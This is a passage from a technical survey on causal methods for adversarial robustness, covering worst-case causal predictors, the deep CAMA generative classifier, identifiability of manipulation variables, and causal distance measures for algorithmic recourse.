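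### The price of relying on causes alone

Cai and colleagues call ŷ = a·x₁ the most robust predictor in their linear model, because no intervention on x₂ or x₃ can change its prediction. On clean data it is less accurate than least squares, with an average squared error of 1 (the variance of u_y) compared with 0.5.

Suppose the adversary shifts x₂ by η in every case. The error of least squares becomes 0.5 + 0.25η², which exceeds 1 only when the shift is larger than √2, or about 1.41. For smaller shifts, using x₂ still gives a lower error than ignoring it. A predictor that gives x₂ an intermediate weight can do better than either. If the adversary can shift x₂ by at most t, the best weight is 1/(2 + t²), or 0.25 for t = √2. The table gives the average squared error of each predictor.

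| Predictor | No shift | Shift of √2 | Shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares, 0.5x₁ + 0.5x₂ − x₃ | 0.50 | 1.00 | 2.75 |
| Intermediate, 0.75x₁ + 0.25x₂ − 0.5x₃ | 0.63 | 0.75 | 1.19 |
| Parent only, x₁ | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A hard intervention can increase the error of least squares as much as a large shift does. If the adversary sets x₂ to 0, its most typical value, the error is 2.25, the same as for a shift of about 2.65. The term −x₃ normally cancels a contribution to x₂, but the intervention removes that contribution, so the term only adds noise.

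The threshold of √2 also assumes that the adversary shifts every case by the same amount. An adversary who knows y can choose the direction of each shift so that it always adds to the existing error. Least squares then does worse than the parent-only predictor once the shifts exceed about 0.68.

An image classifier usually has no parent of Y as input, only the picture, which is an effect of Y. A classifier for handwritten digits that used only parents would have to ignore the picture and predict the most common digit every time. An image classifier therefore has to rely on a child of Y that the adversary can change, and a causal defence has to work out how the adversary changed it. Zhang and colleagues attempt this by estimating M from the image.

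### Worst-case guarantees for causal predictors

The idea that causes make safe predictors generalizes to a setting where an adversary chooses the test distribution from a permitted set, and the best predictor is the one with the smallest worst-case error. Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, start from an invariant set of variables S, meaning that the distribution of Y given S is the same in every training environment. They assume that it stays the same in the test environment and, for the main theorem, that the relation is linear. Regression on S alone then has the smallest worst-case squared error over all test distributions that keep the distribution of Y given S unchanged, because some of them turn the remaining variables into pure noise, and any weight on noise adds error.

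The parents of Y form an invariant set as long as nobody intervenes on Y itself. Other sets may also be invariant, depending on which variables the adversary can set. If the adversary in the linear model can set only x₃, all three variables together form an invariant set by Proposition 2, and least squares is already optimal, with an error of 0.5. If the adversary can set x₂, only the parent is useful and the error is 1. An engineer who can establish that the adversary cannot set x₂ can therefore halve the worst-case error.

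No training data can confirm the assumption about the test environment, and Rojas-Carulla and colleagues doubt that anyone can prove much without a similar one. They also considered a child of Y whose dependence on Y varies randomly across environments, with an average of zero. The average error of a predictor trained on pooled data from all the environments is then no lower than that of a predictor that ignores the child, and it can be higher. If the average dependence is not zero, ignoring the child is guaranteed to lower the average error only when the dependence varies enough.

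In *Anchor regression*, Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018) deal with adversaries of limited strength. Their method needs an "anchor", a variable such as the hospital or experimental batch, which shifts the other variables in the training data and which nothing else in the model causes. It adds a penalty to least squares for errors that the anchor can predict. They proved that in a linear causal model, the penalised error equals the worst-case error over shifts up to a size set by the penalty's weight, γ.

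In their worked example, a hidden cause H affects both X and Y:

X := A + H + ε_X
Y := X + 2H + ε_Y

The anchor A is 1 or −1, and the other terms have variance 1. The causal coefficient of X is 1, but least squares gives about 1.66 because X carries information about H. If someone replaces A with a fixed shift t, the causal coefficient has an error of 5 for every t. The error of least squares is about 3.2 + 0.44t², so the causal coefficient is better only for shifts larger than 2. With γ = 5, anchor regression gives a coefficient of about 1.29, which has the lowest worst-case error for shifts up to √5.

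The guarantee covers only the directions in which the anchor moved the data during training, so it does not cover an adversary who shifts something the anchor never moved. Causal coefficients have a similar limit. In a second example, Rothenhäusler and colleagues shifted the hidden cause instead of X, and the causal coefficient did worse than least squares at every size of shift.

Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020), in *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, study models of the form Y := f(X) + noise, where relations may be nonlinear and a hidden variable may affect both X and the noise. If at least one of the possible interventions makes X independent of the hidden variable, the causal function f has the smallest worst-case squared error. Additive shifts preserve the dependence, so another predictor may have a smaller worst-case error. They also cover shifts to a child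 of Y by rewriting the child as a variable that shares a hidden cause with Y. This explains why, in the linear model, a hard intervention on x₂ favours the parent alone and a limited shift favours a mixture.

A predictor tuned to one set of interventions is at least as good as f in the worst case if the adversary stays within that set. Christiansen and colleagues show that it can be worse than f if the adversary goes outside the set. When the adversary makes a shift of 3, the intermediate predictor in the table, built for shifts up to √2, does worse than the predictor that uses only the parent.

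Christiansen and colleagues' most relevant result for image attacks concerns inputs unlike anything in the training data. Two functions can agree on all the training inputs and differ everywhere else, so the data cannot determine which one is f. A guarantee therefore needs an assumption about how f behaves beyond the data, for example that it continues in a straight line. Nobody has a comparable rule for how a classifier's output should extend from upright digits to tilted ones. Christiansen and colleagues suggest that training on rotated and cropped images helps because it widens the range of inputs the data cover.

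These theorems differ on whether the adversary may use the label. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues allow any dependence between Y and the variables outside S, so their result covers an adversary who knows y. Anchor regression requires the shift to be independent of the noise in Y, which rules out such an adversary. Christiansen and colleagues likewise exclude interventions that depend directly on that noise. Gradient attacks such as PGD use the label, so the last two guarantees do not apply to them.

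Later work has refined the choice of variables. *Which Invariance Should We Transfer?* (2021) shows that using every stable variable does not always give the best worst-case predictor, and gives a condition on the graph under which it does. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) studies the "stable blanket", the smallest set of variables that holds all the information about Y left after removing the children of Y that the adversary sets and everything downstream of them. The paper gives conditions under which this set yields the best worst-case predictor, linear or not. *Robust Optimization in Causal Models and G-Causal Normalizing Flows* (2025) extends the nonlinear theorem of Rojas-Carulla and colleagues from squared error to other losses, which matters because classifiers are rarely trained on squared error.

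Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, seeks a predictor that performs well with high probability over the environments it may encounter, rather than in the worst case. This goal suits a hospital that expects ordinary variation between clinics better than a bank facing forgers, who will look for the unlikely cases where the predictor fails.

### When robustness requires a causal model

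The results so far show that causal knowledge helps. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves a converse, that an agent that adapts well enough to a large enough set of interventions must have learned a causal model of its environment. The agents include classifiers, whose decision is a label and whose utility is the negative loss. The paper measures performance by regret, the gap between the agent's expected utility and that of the best possible policy in the same situation.

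The proof works by questioning the agent. Suppose an optimal agent has to guess a yes-or-no variable Y without seeing any inputs. If Y is "yes" 80% of the time, the agent guesses "yes". If it then learns that, with probability q, someone will force Y to be "no", the chance of "yes" falls to 0.8(1 − q). The agent switches its guess when this chance reaches 0.5, at q = 0.375. An observer who sees where the switch happens can calculate the original 80%. Richens and Everitt show that enough questions of this kind reveal the whole causal graph and its probabilities, for all the variables that affect the utility.

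If the agent has small but nonzero regret, the observer recovers an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to the regret, and may miss weak causal links. Conversely, an approximately correct causal model is enough to find policies with small regret. "Learned" here means that the agent's behaviour contains the same information as a causal model. The theorem does not show that a network stores the graph in any recognisable form.

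The theorem assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment, which is true for most classifiers, and that the best policy depends on the environment's distribution. The theorem holds for almost all environments, except those with finely tuned probabilities. Its strongest requirement is that the agent cope with interventions on *every* variable in the environment, and with random mixtures of those interventions.

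Richens and Everitt count adversarial changes among the shifts that interventions can describe, but a valid attack sets only manipulable causes. Their theorem also needs interventions on Y and its ancestors, which the definition of a valid attack excludes. A classifier could therefore withstand every valid attack without having learned the full causal model. Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle fewer interventions to have learned part of the model, but they have not proved this.

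The theorem depends on measuring performance by regret, as the parent-only predictor x₁ shows. No intervention on x₂ or x₃ affects this predictor, yet nobody could recover b or c from its behaviour. The theorem does not apply to it because its regret is large. Its error on clean data is 1, when 0.5 is possible. If someone announces a shift of 3 in x₂, an agent that knows the equations subtracts 3 and keeps its error at 0.5, while the parent-only predictor's error stays at 1. An agent can guarantee a worst-case error with only a list of the variables to avoid, but to match the best possible predictor after every intervention it has to know how the variables affect one another.

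In the theorem, the agent is told which intervention has taken place, but attackers do not tell a classifier what they have changed. Richens and Everitt point out that unannounced interventions are harder to handle, so handling them requires at least the same knowledge. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) studies agents that see only their own history and must infer from it what has changed, so any knowledge of the environment has to be in their memory. It also credits Ceriscioli and Mohan with extending the theorem in 2025 to sequences of decisions in which the agent's actions do affect the environment. *General agents contain world models* (2025) compares adapting to a changed environment with pursuing new goals in the same one, and concludes that they require different degrees of causal knowledge.

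## Why manipulable causes must be separated from fixed ones

A classifier has to infer from its inputs what an attacker has changed. Zhang and colleagues argue that this calls for a model with separate variables for the manipulable causes M and the fixed causes Z. Of the four factors in p(m)p(z)p(y)p(x|y,z,m), a valid attack changes only p(m), the distribution of the manipulable causes. It doesn't change how common each class is, how the fixed causes vary or, by modularity, how Y, Z and M together produce X. A model with a separate M can re-estimate p(m) from the attacked inputs and keep the other three factors. If a model mixes M and Z in a single variable, its designers can either leave the model unchanged, so that it misreads the attacked inputs, or refit it, including what it had already learned correctly about Z.

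The factor p(x|y,z,m) is worth keeping because a manipulation often works the same way for every class. *Learning Independent Causal Mechanisms* (2017) gives the example of translation, which moves an object across the picture whatever the object is. The system in that paper learned without labels to undo transformations, using ordinary digits and a mixture of transformed ones.

### An example with one number

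Let X = Y + M, where Y is 0 or 1 with equal odds and M = 0 throughout training. A classifier that outputs 1 whenever X is above 0.5 is then always right. If an attacker sets M = 1 for every input, X becomes 1 or 2. Both values are above the threshold, so accuracy falls to 50%.

A defender who knows that X = Y + M can undo this attack using a batch of unlabelled inputs. If the attacker applies the same value m to both classes, the inputs are m and m + 1. About half the inputs in the batch are 1s and half are 2s, so M must be 1. The defender subtracts 1 from each input, and accuracy returns to 100%.

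A single input would not have been enough, because X = 1 could come from Y = 0 and M = 1 or from Y = 1 and M = 0. The batch has to contain both classes, which happens 99.8% of the time with ten inputs. The defender also has to assume that both classes still occur. If the attacked inputs could all belong to class 1, a mixture of M = 0 and M = 1 would produce the same batch. *Unsupervised optimal deep transfer learning for classification under general conditional shift* (2025) includes this assumption among its conditions for recovering the joint distribution of inputs and labels from unlabelled data.

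The repair also depends on M being independent of Y. If the attacker sets M = 1 exactly when Y = 0, every input equals 1, and no method can do better than guessing. The defender can tell that something is wrong, because an independent M would have produced inputs with two different values, but can't tell which inputs were originally 0s.

Adapting to the batch can even do harm. If the attacker adds 2 to every 0 and leaves the 1s alone, the batch again has equal numbers of 1s and 2s, as if M had been 1 throughout. A defender who subtracts 1 gets every label wrong, while the old threshold would have gotten half of them right.

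Adding Z to the example gives X = Y + Z + M, where Z is normally distributed around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.1, like small differences in handwriting. After the attack, the inputs cluster around 1 and 2. If the model has a separate M, the defender has to estimate only one number, and the average of 100 inputs gives it to within about 0.05. If the model instead has a single variable L = Z + M, the defender has to re-estimate the whole distribution of L, including the spread of 0.1, which was already correct before the attack. This could be done in this example with enough data, but separating M from Z means the defender needs fewer inputs and has fewer ways to go wrong.

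Any defender who learns from a batch depends on the honesty of whoever supplied it. Suppose the defender estimates M as the batch average minus 0.5. The attacker sets M = 1 for 95 inputs out of 100 and makes the other five equal −18.5. The average is then 0.5, so the defender estimates M as 0 and returns to the old threshold, which gives 50% accuracy on the 95. *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation* (2023) demonstrates the same weakness in image networks that adjust themselves to each test batch. When malicious images made up 5% of a batch, targeted attacks on the other images succeeded more than 92% of the time on ImageNet-C, a collection of corrupted photographs. The attack in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation* (2026) is harder to notice, because the adapted network behaves normally except on inputs that carry a trigger, which it misclassifies.

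### Deep CAMA

Zhang and colleagues built the separation into a generative classifier, the deep causal manipulation augmented model (deep CAMA). *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (2018) had already argued for this kind of classifier. It proposed learning how causes produce the input and then searching for the causes that fit a given input, and it concluded that such a system "cannot be fooled". That can be true only when the input determines its class. For example, even a perfect model of X = Y + M cannot classify an input of 1, because more than one value of Y can produce it, each with a different value of M.

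Deep CAMA is a variational autoencoder, a model with a generative network that produces data from hidden variables and an inference network that estimates those variables from the data. The generative network has the four factors given above, with Y, Z and M as independent causes of X.

To model the factor p(x|y,z,m), separate networks turn y, z and m into three lists of features, h_Y, h_Z and h_M. A merging network combines them and outputs a distribution over images. In the version for handwritten digits, z has 64 numbers and m has 32.

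The inference half works in two stages:

q(z, m|x, y) = q(m|x) q(z|x, y, m)

One network, q(m|x), estimates m from the image alone. Another estimates z from the image, the class and m. Leaving y out of q(m|x) is a simplification that the causal graph doesn't justify, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Y and M are usually dependent once X is known. In the example above, if X = 1, then M is 1 for class 0 and 0 for class 1. The simplification is useful because it lets the network estimate m for test images, which have no labels.

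**Training.** The natural goal is to make the training data as probable as possible, but computing p(x, y) exactly would mean summing over every possible style. Variational autoencoders instead maximise a lower bound on its logarithm, called the ELBO (evidence lower bound). The closer q comes to the true distribution of the hidden variables, the tighter the bound. For clean images, deep CAMA sets m to a null value, and the bound is

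ELBO(x, y, do(m = 0)) = E[ log p(x|y, z, m = 0) p(y) p(z) / q(z|x, y, m = 0) ]

where E averages over styles z drawn from q(z|x, y, m = 0). The formula doesn't contain q(m|x), so clean images don't train the digit model to detect a manipulation. They don't show it what a manipulation does to an image either, because the merging network receives the features of m = 0 every time. Clean training only reserves a place for M.

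If manipulated images with class labels are also available, the model infers m along with z:

ELBO(x, y) = E[ log p(x, y, z, m) / ( q(z|x, y, m) q(m|x) ) ]

Training maximises a weighted average of the two bounds, with weight λ on the mean over the clean images and 1 − λ on the mean over the manipulated ones. The training data must mark each image as clean or manipulated, but need not record what the manipulation was. If the manipulation is known, m can be set to a known value m₀ instead of 0.

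**Prediction.** Given a test image x, deep CAMA applies Bayes' rule by sampling:

1. Draw a manipulation m from q(m|x).
2. For each class c, draw K styles z from q(z|x, c, m).
3. For each style, compute p(x|c, z, m) p(c) p(z) / q(z|x, c, m), and average the K results.
4. Divide each class's average by the sum over all classes.

Step 3 divides by q to correct for the inference network picking styles that suit the image. If the averages are 0.03 for a 4, 0.01 for a 9 and almost nothing for the other digits, the classifier gives a 75% chance of a 4.

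In their experiments, Zhang and colleagues drew a single m from q(m|x) for each image, so the classification of an upside-down 6 depends on the draw. The class 6 explains the image if m is a half turn, and the class 9 explains it if m is no turn.

**Fine-tuning.** The model adapts to an unknown manipulation by training a little further on unlabelled test images. Only two networks change, the one that turns m into the features h_M and the one that computes q(m|x). The networks for Y and Z and the merging network stay as they were. Since the class of a test image is unknown, the bound sums over all of them:

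ELBO(x) = log Σ_c exp ELBO(x, y_c)

Fine-tuning maximises α times the mean bound on the original training data plus 1 − α times the mean of ELBO(x) on the test data. The aim is to find a manipulation that makes each test image a plausible picture of some digit, without spoiling the fit to the training images. The defender in the example found M = 1 by the same reasoning.

This procedure doesn't directly match the argument for it. In the argument, an attack changes p(m) but not p(x|y,z,m), whereas fine-tuning changes part of the network for p(x|y,z,m) and not p(m). The two can be reconciled because the merging network receives m only through h_M. Retraining the network that produces h_M changes the distribution of h_M, so h_M acts as the manipulable cause and the merging network as the stable mechanism.

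After training on clean images alone, however, the merging network has received only one value of h_M, and the data do not determine how it will handle another. Christiansen and colleagues' result about inputs outside the training range applies here, because two networks can agree on every clean image and still produce quite different images from the same new h_M. Zhang and colleagues made the merging network shallow and the M network deep to limit the damage that fine-tuning might do to generalization. Whether a new h_M moves the digit or garbles it has to be tested, and in their tests fine-tuning improved accuracy on shifted digits.

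The fine-tuning objective also has the same weakness as the defender who got every label wrong, because it rewards any manipulation that turns the test images into plausible digits, even the wrong ones. *Partial Identifiability for Domain Adaptation* (Kong, Xie et al., 2022) describes this risk for collections of digits where each collection has its own angle of rotation. If the model allows too flexible a change between collections, it may match the 1s in one collection with the 9s in another.

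**Tabular data.** When the classifier sees separate variables instead of an image, deep CAMA uses the Markov blanket of Y, with parents a, children x and co-parents c:

p(a, c, y, z, m, x) = p(a) p(c) p(y|a) p(z) p(m) p(x|y, c, z, m)

The inference network becomes q(m|x) q(z|x, y, m, a, c), and training, prediction and fine-tuning work as before. One kind of permitted attack changes a co-parent, for example by giving patients an allergy. It needs no fine-tuning, because the allergy is observed and p(x|y,c,z,m) accounts for it. The other kind changes the children themselves, and M represents these unobserved changes. Zhang and colleagues mention pain scales, which people use by different standards. If patients at a new clinic rate the same pain one point higher, fine-tuning can in principle correct for the extra point. It can't help if the clinic gives everyone a strong painkiller and all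 the ratings drop to zero.

This version requires knowing which variables are parents, children and co-parents. Zhang and colleagues assume that experts or a causal discovery algorithm, which infers a graph from data, have already identified them.

### The dispute over whether the split is needed

One NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Zhang and colleagues found the method technically sound but its contribution marginal. The reviewer saw Deep CAMA for images as a conditional variational autoencoder, an existing kind of model that generates data given a label, with its hidden variable split in two. The reviewer saw no evidence that the split was necessary, since variational autoencoders can be good at separating factors by themselves, and suggested that a comparison with a stronger baseline than an ordinary discriminative network would show whether it was.

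They replied that this was a misunderstanding and that the image model was only part of their proposal, which also included the definition of a valid attack, the version for general causal graphs and the fine-tuning. They also added results for a conditional variational autoencoder and for a deep variational information bottleneck, a classifier that passes the image through a noisy, compressed code. Deep CAMA did better against PGD. The reviewer judged the three models' results on vertically shifted digits "very tight" and left the assessment unchanged.

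The reviewer then rightly asked for the two rival models to be fine-tuned as well. The published comparison lacks this control, so it can't separate the benefit of the split from the benefit of seeing the test data. A model with one hidden variable has no networks reserved for M, so fine-tuning it would require deciding which weights to update. The best reason for the split is that it avoids this decision. Showing that this matters would require a comparison between updating only the M networks and updating everything connected to a single hidden variable.

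The same reviewer's objection to the do-notation is correct for training on clean images, whatever the causal graph, because M is 0 in every clean image and so can't be correlated with the digit. The notation starts to matter when the training set includes manipulated images, where M and the digit may be correlated. A model with separate factors p(m) and p(y) leaves out that correlation by design.

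A second reviewer asked what information the model needs during training, and compared it with invariant risk minimization, a method that looks for features whose relation to the label is the same in every training environment. Both need information about which images come from which source. The reply said that an invariant method trained on centred digits and on digits moved 50% to the left will very likely fail on digits moved 50% to the right, because it has learned to ignore the leftward shift and cannot estimate the rightward one. A model that re-estimates M at test time at least has a chance of finding the new shift.

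### Whether data can separate M from Z

In deep CAMA, m is 0 for every clean image, so Y and Z have to account for everything that varies in the clean data. If the photographs were taken in different lighting, lighting becomes part of Z, even though an attacker could change it with a lamp. The learned M contains whatever distinguishes the manipulated images from the clean ones. The definition of a valid attack instead separates causes by whether the adversary can set them.

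This does little harm while the attacker stays within the range of lighting in the training data, because the model infers z separately for each image. A much darker picture is a greater problem because fine-tuning leaves the Z networks frozen, so the M networks would have to learn about lighting from scratch. The first reviewer had a related worry and suggested an explicit penalty to keep Z and M independent. A penalty might stop the two from storing the same information, but it wouldn't move lighting from Z to M. That requires a clean set with constant lighting and a manipulated set with varying lighting.

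Even with suitable data, a model may not find the right split. The technical question is whether the hidden variables are identifiable, meaning that unlimited data would determine them, apart from harmless changes such as measuring an angle in different units.

For unlabelled data alone, the answer is no. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that any set of independent hidden variables has infinitely many substitutes that mix all of them together and generate exactly the same data. For two independent standard normal variables z₁ and z₂, one substitute is

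(z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2

The substitutes are also independent and standard normal. If z₁ is the slant of a digit and z₂ its position, a model that uses the substitutes fits the images perfectly, but changing either substitute changes both slant and position.

Ordinary training could still happen to favour the right variables despite the theorem, so they also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no way to pick out the good models without knowing the true factors. This undercuts the reviewer's suggestion that a variational autoencoder would separate M from Z unaided. It doesn't rule out deep CAMA, which also uses class labels and marks showing which images were manipulated.

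#### A clean set and a manipulated set

Lopez, Huetter and colleagues (2024), in *Toward the Identifiability of Comparative Deep Generative Models*, studied almost exactly this kind of help. Biologists often compare a background dataset, such as healthy cells, with a target dataset, such as diseased ones. Comparative deep generative models have a variable z that is active in both datasets and a variable s that is zero in the background data. Lopez and colleagues write the background distribution as p(x|do(s = 0)). Apart from the class label, s corresponds to deep CAMA's M.

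Two datasets are not enough in general to rule out a false model. In one counterexample, z is a pair of independent, normally distributed numbers (z₁, z₂), and the false model rotates this pair by an angle s. In the background data, s is 0, so there is no rotation. In the target data, the pairs form a round cloud that looks the same after any rotation. The false model therefore fits both datasets perfectly. But if z₁ were slant and z₂ thickness, it would describe clean digits correctly and, for a manipulation with s at 90°, report the thickness in place of the slant.

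An error like this doesn't affect accuracy on data like the training sets, as long as the false model gives each image the same probability under each class as the true model does. It matters when a new manipulation appears and the defender re-estimates M while holding Z fixed, as deep CAMA does.

Lopez and colleagues then proved that the counterexample cannot arise if the true function from hidden variables to data and the learned one are both continuous, never send two settings of the variables to the same output, and consist of flat pieces, as in a network built from ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged). The guarantee also requires the model to have the right number of hidden variables, and they show that it fails when the model has too many. Deep CAMA has ReLU units, but it gives M 32 numbers, while a horizontal and vertical shift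 needs only two. In simulations by Lopez and colleagues, extra penalties in training helped considerably when the number of hidden variables was wrong, although no theorem covers that case.

#### Pairs of images

Matched pairs give more information than two separate sets. In *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021), each pair consists of an image and an altered copy with the same "content" and a different "style". For a defence against attacks, the content would be Y and Z together, and the style would be M. The paper describes the altered copy as a counterfactual in which the content and the noise stay the same and only the style's mechanism changes. A valid attack produces the same kind of copy.

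Their main theorem concerns an encoder, a network that turns an image into a short list of numbers. Training pushes it to give both images in a pair the same list, and otherwise to spread its outputs as widely as possible. If the output depended on style, the two images would get different lists, so the encoder must discard style. To spread its outputs fully, it must also keep all the content. With unlimited data, the output is an invertible function of the content alone. The theorem assumes that hidden variables and images determine each other, that every part of the style has some chance of changing, and that the designer knows how many numbers the content needs. It allows style to depend on content, so M may be an effect of Y, a case that deep CAMA does not consider.

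In simulations that met these conditions, von Kügelgen and colleagues predicted the content from the encoder's output almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.98 and 1. Recovering the content was harder with computer-generated pictures of seven kinds of object. The table shows how well they recovered the object's class and the background colour for each way of producing the pairs. Random guessing would get the class right 14% of the time.

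| Difference between the two images | Class, share correct | Background colour, R² |
|---|---|---|
| Colours distorted | 0.42 | 0.01 |
| Small crops | 0.14 | 1.00 |
| Small crops and distorted colours | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Image rotated | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| Object rotated before rendering | 1.00 | 0.97 |

When small crops were the only augmentation, the encoder could match the pairs by background colour and ignore the object. Distorting the colours too removed that shortcut. Rotating the object before rendering preserved its class, but rotating the rendered image did not, so editing pixels can be a poor substitute for intervening on the cause itself.

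Pairs are easy to make when software can carry out the manipulation, since anyone who shifts a digit to make a manipulated training set could keep the original beside it. Deep CAMA uses only whether each image is clean or manipulated, not the pairing. *SplitJEPA* (2026) extends the result for pairs to the part that varies. If no direction of variation stays constant across all the pairs, its method recovers both the shared and the varying variables, each up to a rotation within its own group, without a network that reconstructs the images. A defender who wants to estimate M, rather than just ignore it, needs the varying part too.

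#### Unmatched collections

Pairs are often unavailable for manipulations that happen outside a computer. For example, nobody has images of the same cheque in the same handwriting both with and without a forger's lighting. Researchers have therefore looked for conditions under which collections of unpaired examples are enough.

*Content-Style Learning from Unaligned Domains* (Shrestha and Fu, 2024) requires content to have the same distribution in every collection and to be independent of style. It proves that as few as two collections can then determine both content and style. The number of hidden variables need not be known, because the method makes style use as few as possible. Without that rule, a model could store the entire image as style and leave the content blank. A 2026 tutorial, *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond*, presents this method as an exception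 to the usual practice of fixing the numbers of hidden variables in advance.

The theorem does not cover deep CAMA's clean set, because it requires every combination of content and style to have a positive probability density in every collection, and M is always 0 in clean images. It also requires the styles to differ enough between collections, and the formal condition is strict enough to exclude some ordinary pairs of collections. Suppose horizontal shifts are normally distributed around 0 in one collection and around 1 in the other, with the same spread. Shifts between 0 and 1 are then equally common in both, which violates the condition as written, although a weaker condition may be enough for the proof.

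*Content-Style Identification via Differential Independence* (Timilsina, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) keeps that condition but drops independence, which often fails in practice, since the way light falls depends on the object. It assumes instead that a small change in content and a small change in style alter the data in orthogonal directions, meaning that multiplying the two patterns of pixel changes value by value gives products that sum to zero. In an image of a digit, for example, the content could be slant and the style horizontal position. Moving the digit to the right changes the pixels along its upright edges. Slanting it changes the same pixels, but moves the top half to the right and the bottom half to the left. For a plain 1, the products from the two halves cancel, so the directions are orthogonal. They are not orthogonal for a 9, because it has more upright edges in its top half.

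Timilsina and colleagues prove that when the directions are only roughly orthogonal, the method still recovers the content, but the learned style may contain traces of it. In the example, the estimate of position would depend partly on slant. This is acceptable for a classifier that only needs to discard M, but a defence that re-estimates M and corrects for it would carry the error into its correction.

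#### Unlabelled data from an attacked source

All of these results concern the training data. At test time, the defender must apply the learned split to unlabelled inputs from a new source. Kong and colleagues point out that infinitely many joint distributions of inputs and labels fit the same unlabelled inputs. Their solution uses several labelled collections. If n hidden variables change between collections, 2n + 1 sufficiently different collections determine them, provided the hidden variables are independent within each collection. That means five collections for a horizontal and a vertical shift, and 65 for 32 separate changing variables, the size of deep CAMA's M. They also assume that each class is equally common in every collection.

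Later work has relaxed the independence assumption. *Should Bias be Eliminated?* (2025) proves that variables whose distribution given the label is the same in every environment can similarly be separated from those whose distribution changes. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) recovers individual hidden variables and the causal graph among them, although each variable may remain mixed with some of its parents. For example, if a forger's pen affects the writer's style, the learned style might include some of the pen's effect.

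Ng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A General Representation-Based Approach to Multi-Source Domain Adaptation*, come closest to the tabular version of deep CAMA. They show that recovering the Markov blanket of Y as a single block is often not enough. The block holds all the information about Y, but if its distribution changes, the defender can't tell whether the class frequencies or the mechanism that generates the children changed, and each needs a different correction. With enough varied collections and a restriction on the links between hidden variables, they can separate the parents, children and co-parents. Under further conditions, they can also recover the label distribution in the new, unlabelled collection.

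One of those conditions is that two different classes must not look the same after different changes. Handwritten digits violate it if they can be turned upside down, since an upside-down 6 looks like an upright 9. The example X = Y + M also violates it, since class 0 shifted by 1 gives the same X as class 1 unshifted. The defender in that example succeeded only by assuming that the attacker had changed both classes in the same way. Ng and colleagues let each class change in its own way, so they have to rule out such overlaps instead.

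## How large an intervention may be: distance measured through the causal model

The definition of a valid attack allows an adversary who can turn the paper to turn it by 5° or by 180°. Most adversaries have limited means, and no classifier can withstand every attack, so a defender also needs to decide how large an intervention to defend against. A norm on the inputs is a poor measure of an intervention's size, because a single intervention can change several inputs at once. Researchers working on loans, sentencing and other tabular data have proposed measuring the change in the exogenous noise instead.

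### Moving the noise instead of the data

Let F be the function that runs the structural equations and turns noise u into observed variables v. If every v comes from exactly one u, F has an inverse, and the set of permitted changes is

B(v) = F(B(F⁻¹(v)))

This carries out abduction, action and prediction for every shift of the noise by at most Δ. Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and Schölkopf (2021), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, built such sets from additive interventions. Ehyaei, Mohammadi and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Adversarial Perturbations for Individual Fairness and Robustness in Heterogeneous Data Spaces*, gave the formula above. The two versions agree when the noise in each equation is additive, because adding δ to the noise is then the same as adding δ to the variable.

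Take an invented model with two variables:

V₁ := U₁
V₂ := 2V₁ + U₂

Suppose a case starts at (0, 0), where both noise terms are 0. The table compares the ordinary length of three moves with their causal distance, the length of the change in noise.

| Move to | Change in noise | Ordinary length | Causal cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 2) | (1, 0) | 2.24 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | (1, −2) | 1 | 2.24 |

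Raising V₁ by 1 also raises V₂ by 2, so the longest move in the table, to (1, 2), needs only one intervention of size 1. The move to (1, 0) is shorter but needs a second intervention to bring V₂ back down. A norm ball of radius 1 therefore contains (1, 0) but not (1, 2), while the causal ball of the same radius does the reverse. The causal ball is an ellipse with the same area as the circular norm ball, and it extends 2.41 from its center in its longest direction and 0.41 in its shortest.

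The choice of ball changes which classifiers look fragile. The score V₂ − 2V₁ depends only on U₂, so it can change by at most Δ within the causal ball of radius Δ. Within the norm ball it can change by up to 2.24Δ. The score V₁ + V₂ can change by up to 3.16Δ within the causal ball but only 1.41Δ within the norm ball. A defender who tests V₁ + V₂ with a norm ball will underestimate what an attacker can do by raising V₁.

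The causal cost also depends on the units of the noise. If U₂ usually varies by only 0.1, the move to (0, 1) is very unusual, yet it has the same causal cost as an ordinary change in U₁. Dominguez-Olmedo et al. standardised the features to reduce this problem. In the Adult dataset, a set of census records, a radius of 0.1 then allows a person's age to change by up to 1.36 years.

### Advice that survives small changes

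Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues developed their version of the ball for algorithmic recourse, which means telling people what they could change to reverse an unfavourable decision. A bank might promise a loan to an applicant who increases their savings by a certain amount. If the applicant saves that much but their working hours fall slightly in the meantime, the classifier may still reject them. The bank then has to break its promise or make a loan it expects to go bad.

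They proved that, under mild conditions, the recourse requiring the least effort always has this weakness. The conditions are that larger changes take more effort, anyone who can make a change can also make part of it, and the noise is additive. The least-effort action takes the applicant exactly to the decision boundary, since an action that went further could be cut back. An arbitrarily small shift can then put the applicant back on the wrong side.

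For a linear classifier and linear equations, the remedy is to aim at a higher threshold. Suppose savings equal income plus noise, and the bank approves anyone whose income and savings add up to at least a certain total. An applicant who is 1 short can raise their income by 0.5, which also raises their savings by 0.5. Within a causal ball of radius 0.1, the worst shift lowers the total by 0.1 × √5, or about 0.22. To be approved despite that shift, the applicant must make up 1.22 instead of 1, which takes 0.61 more income.

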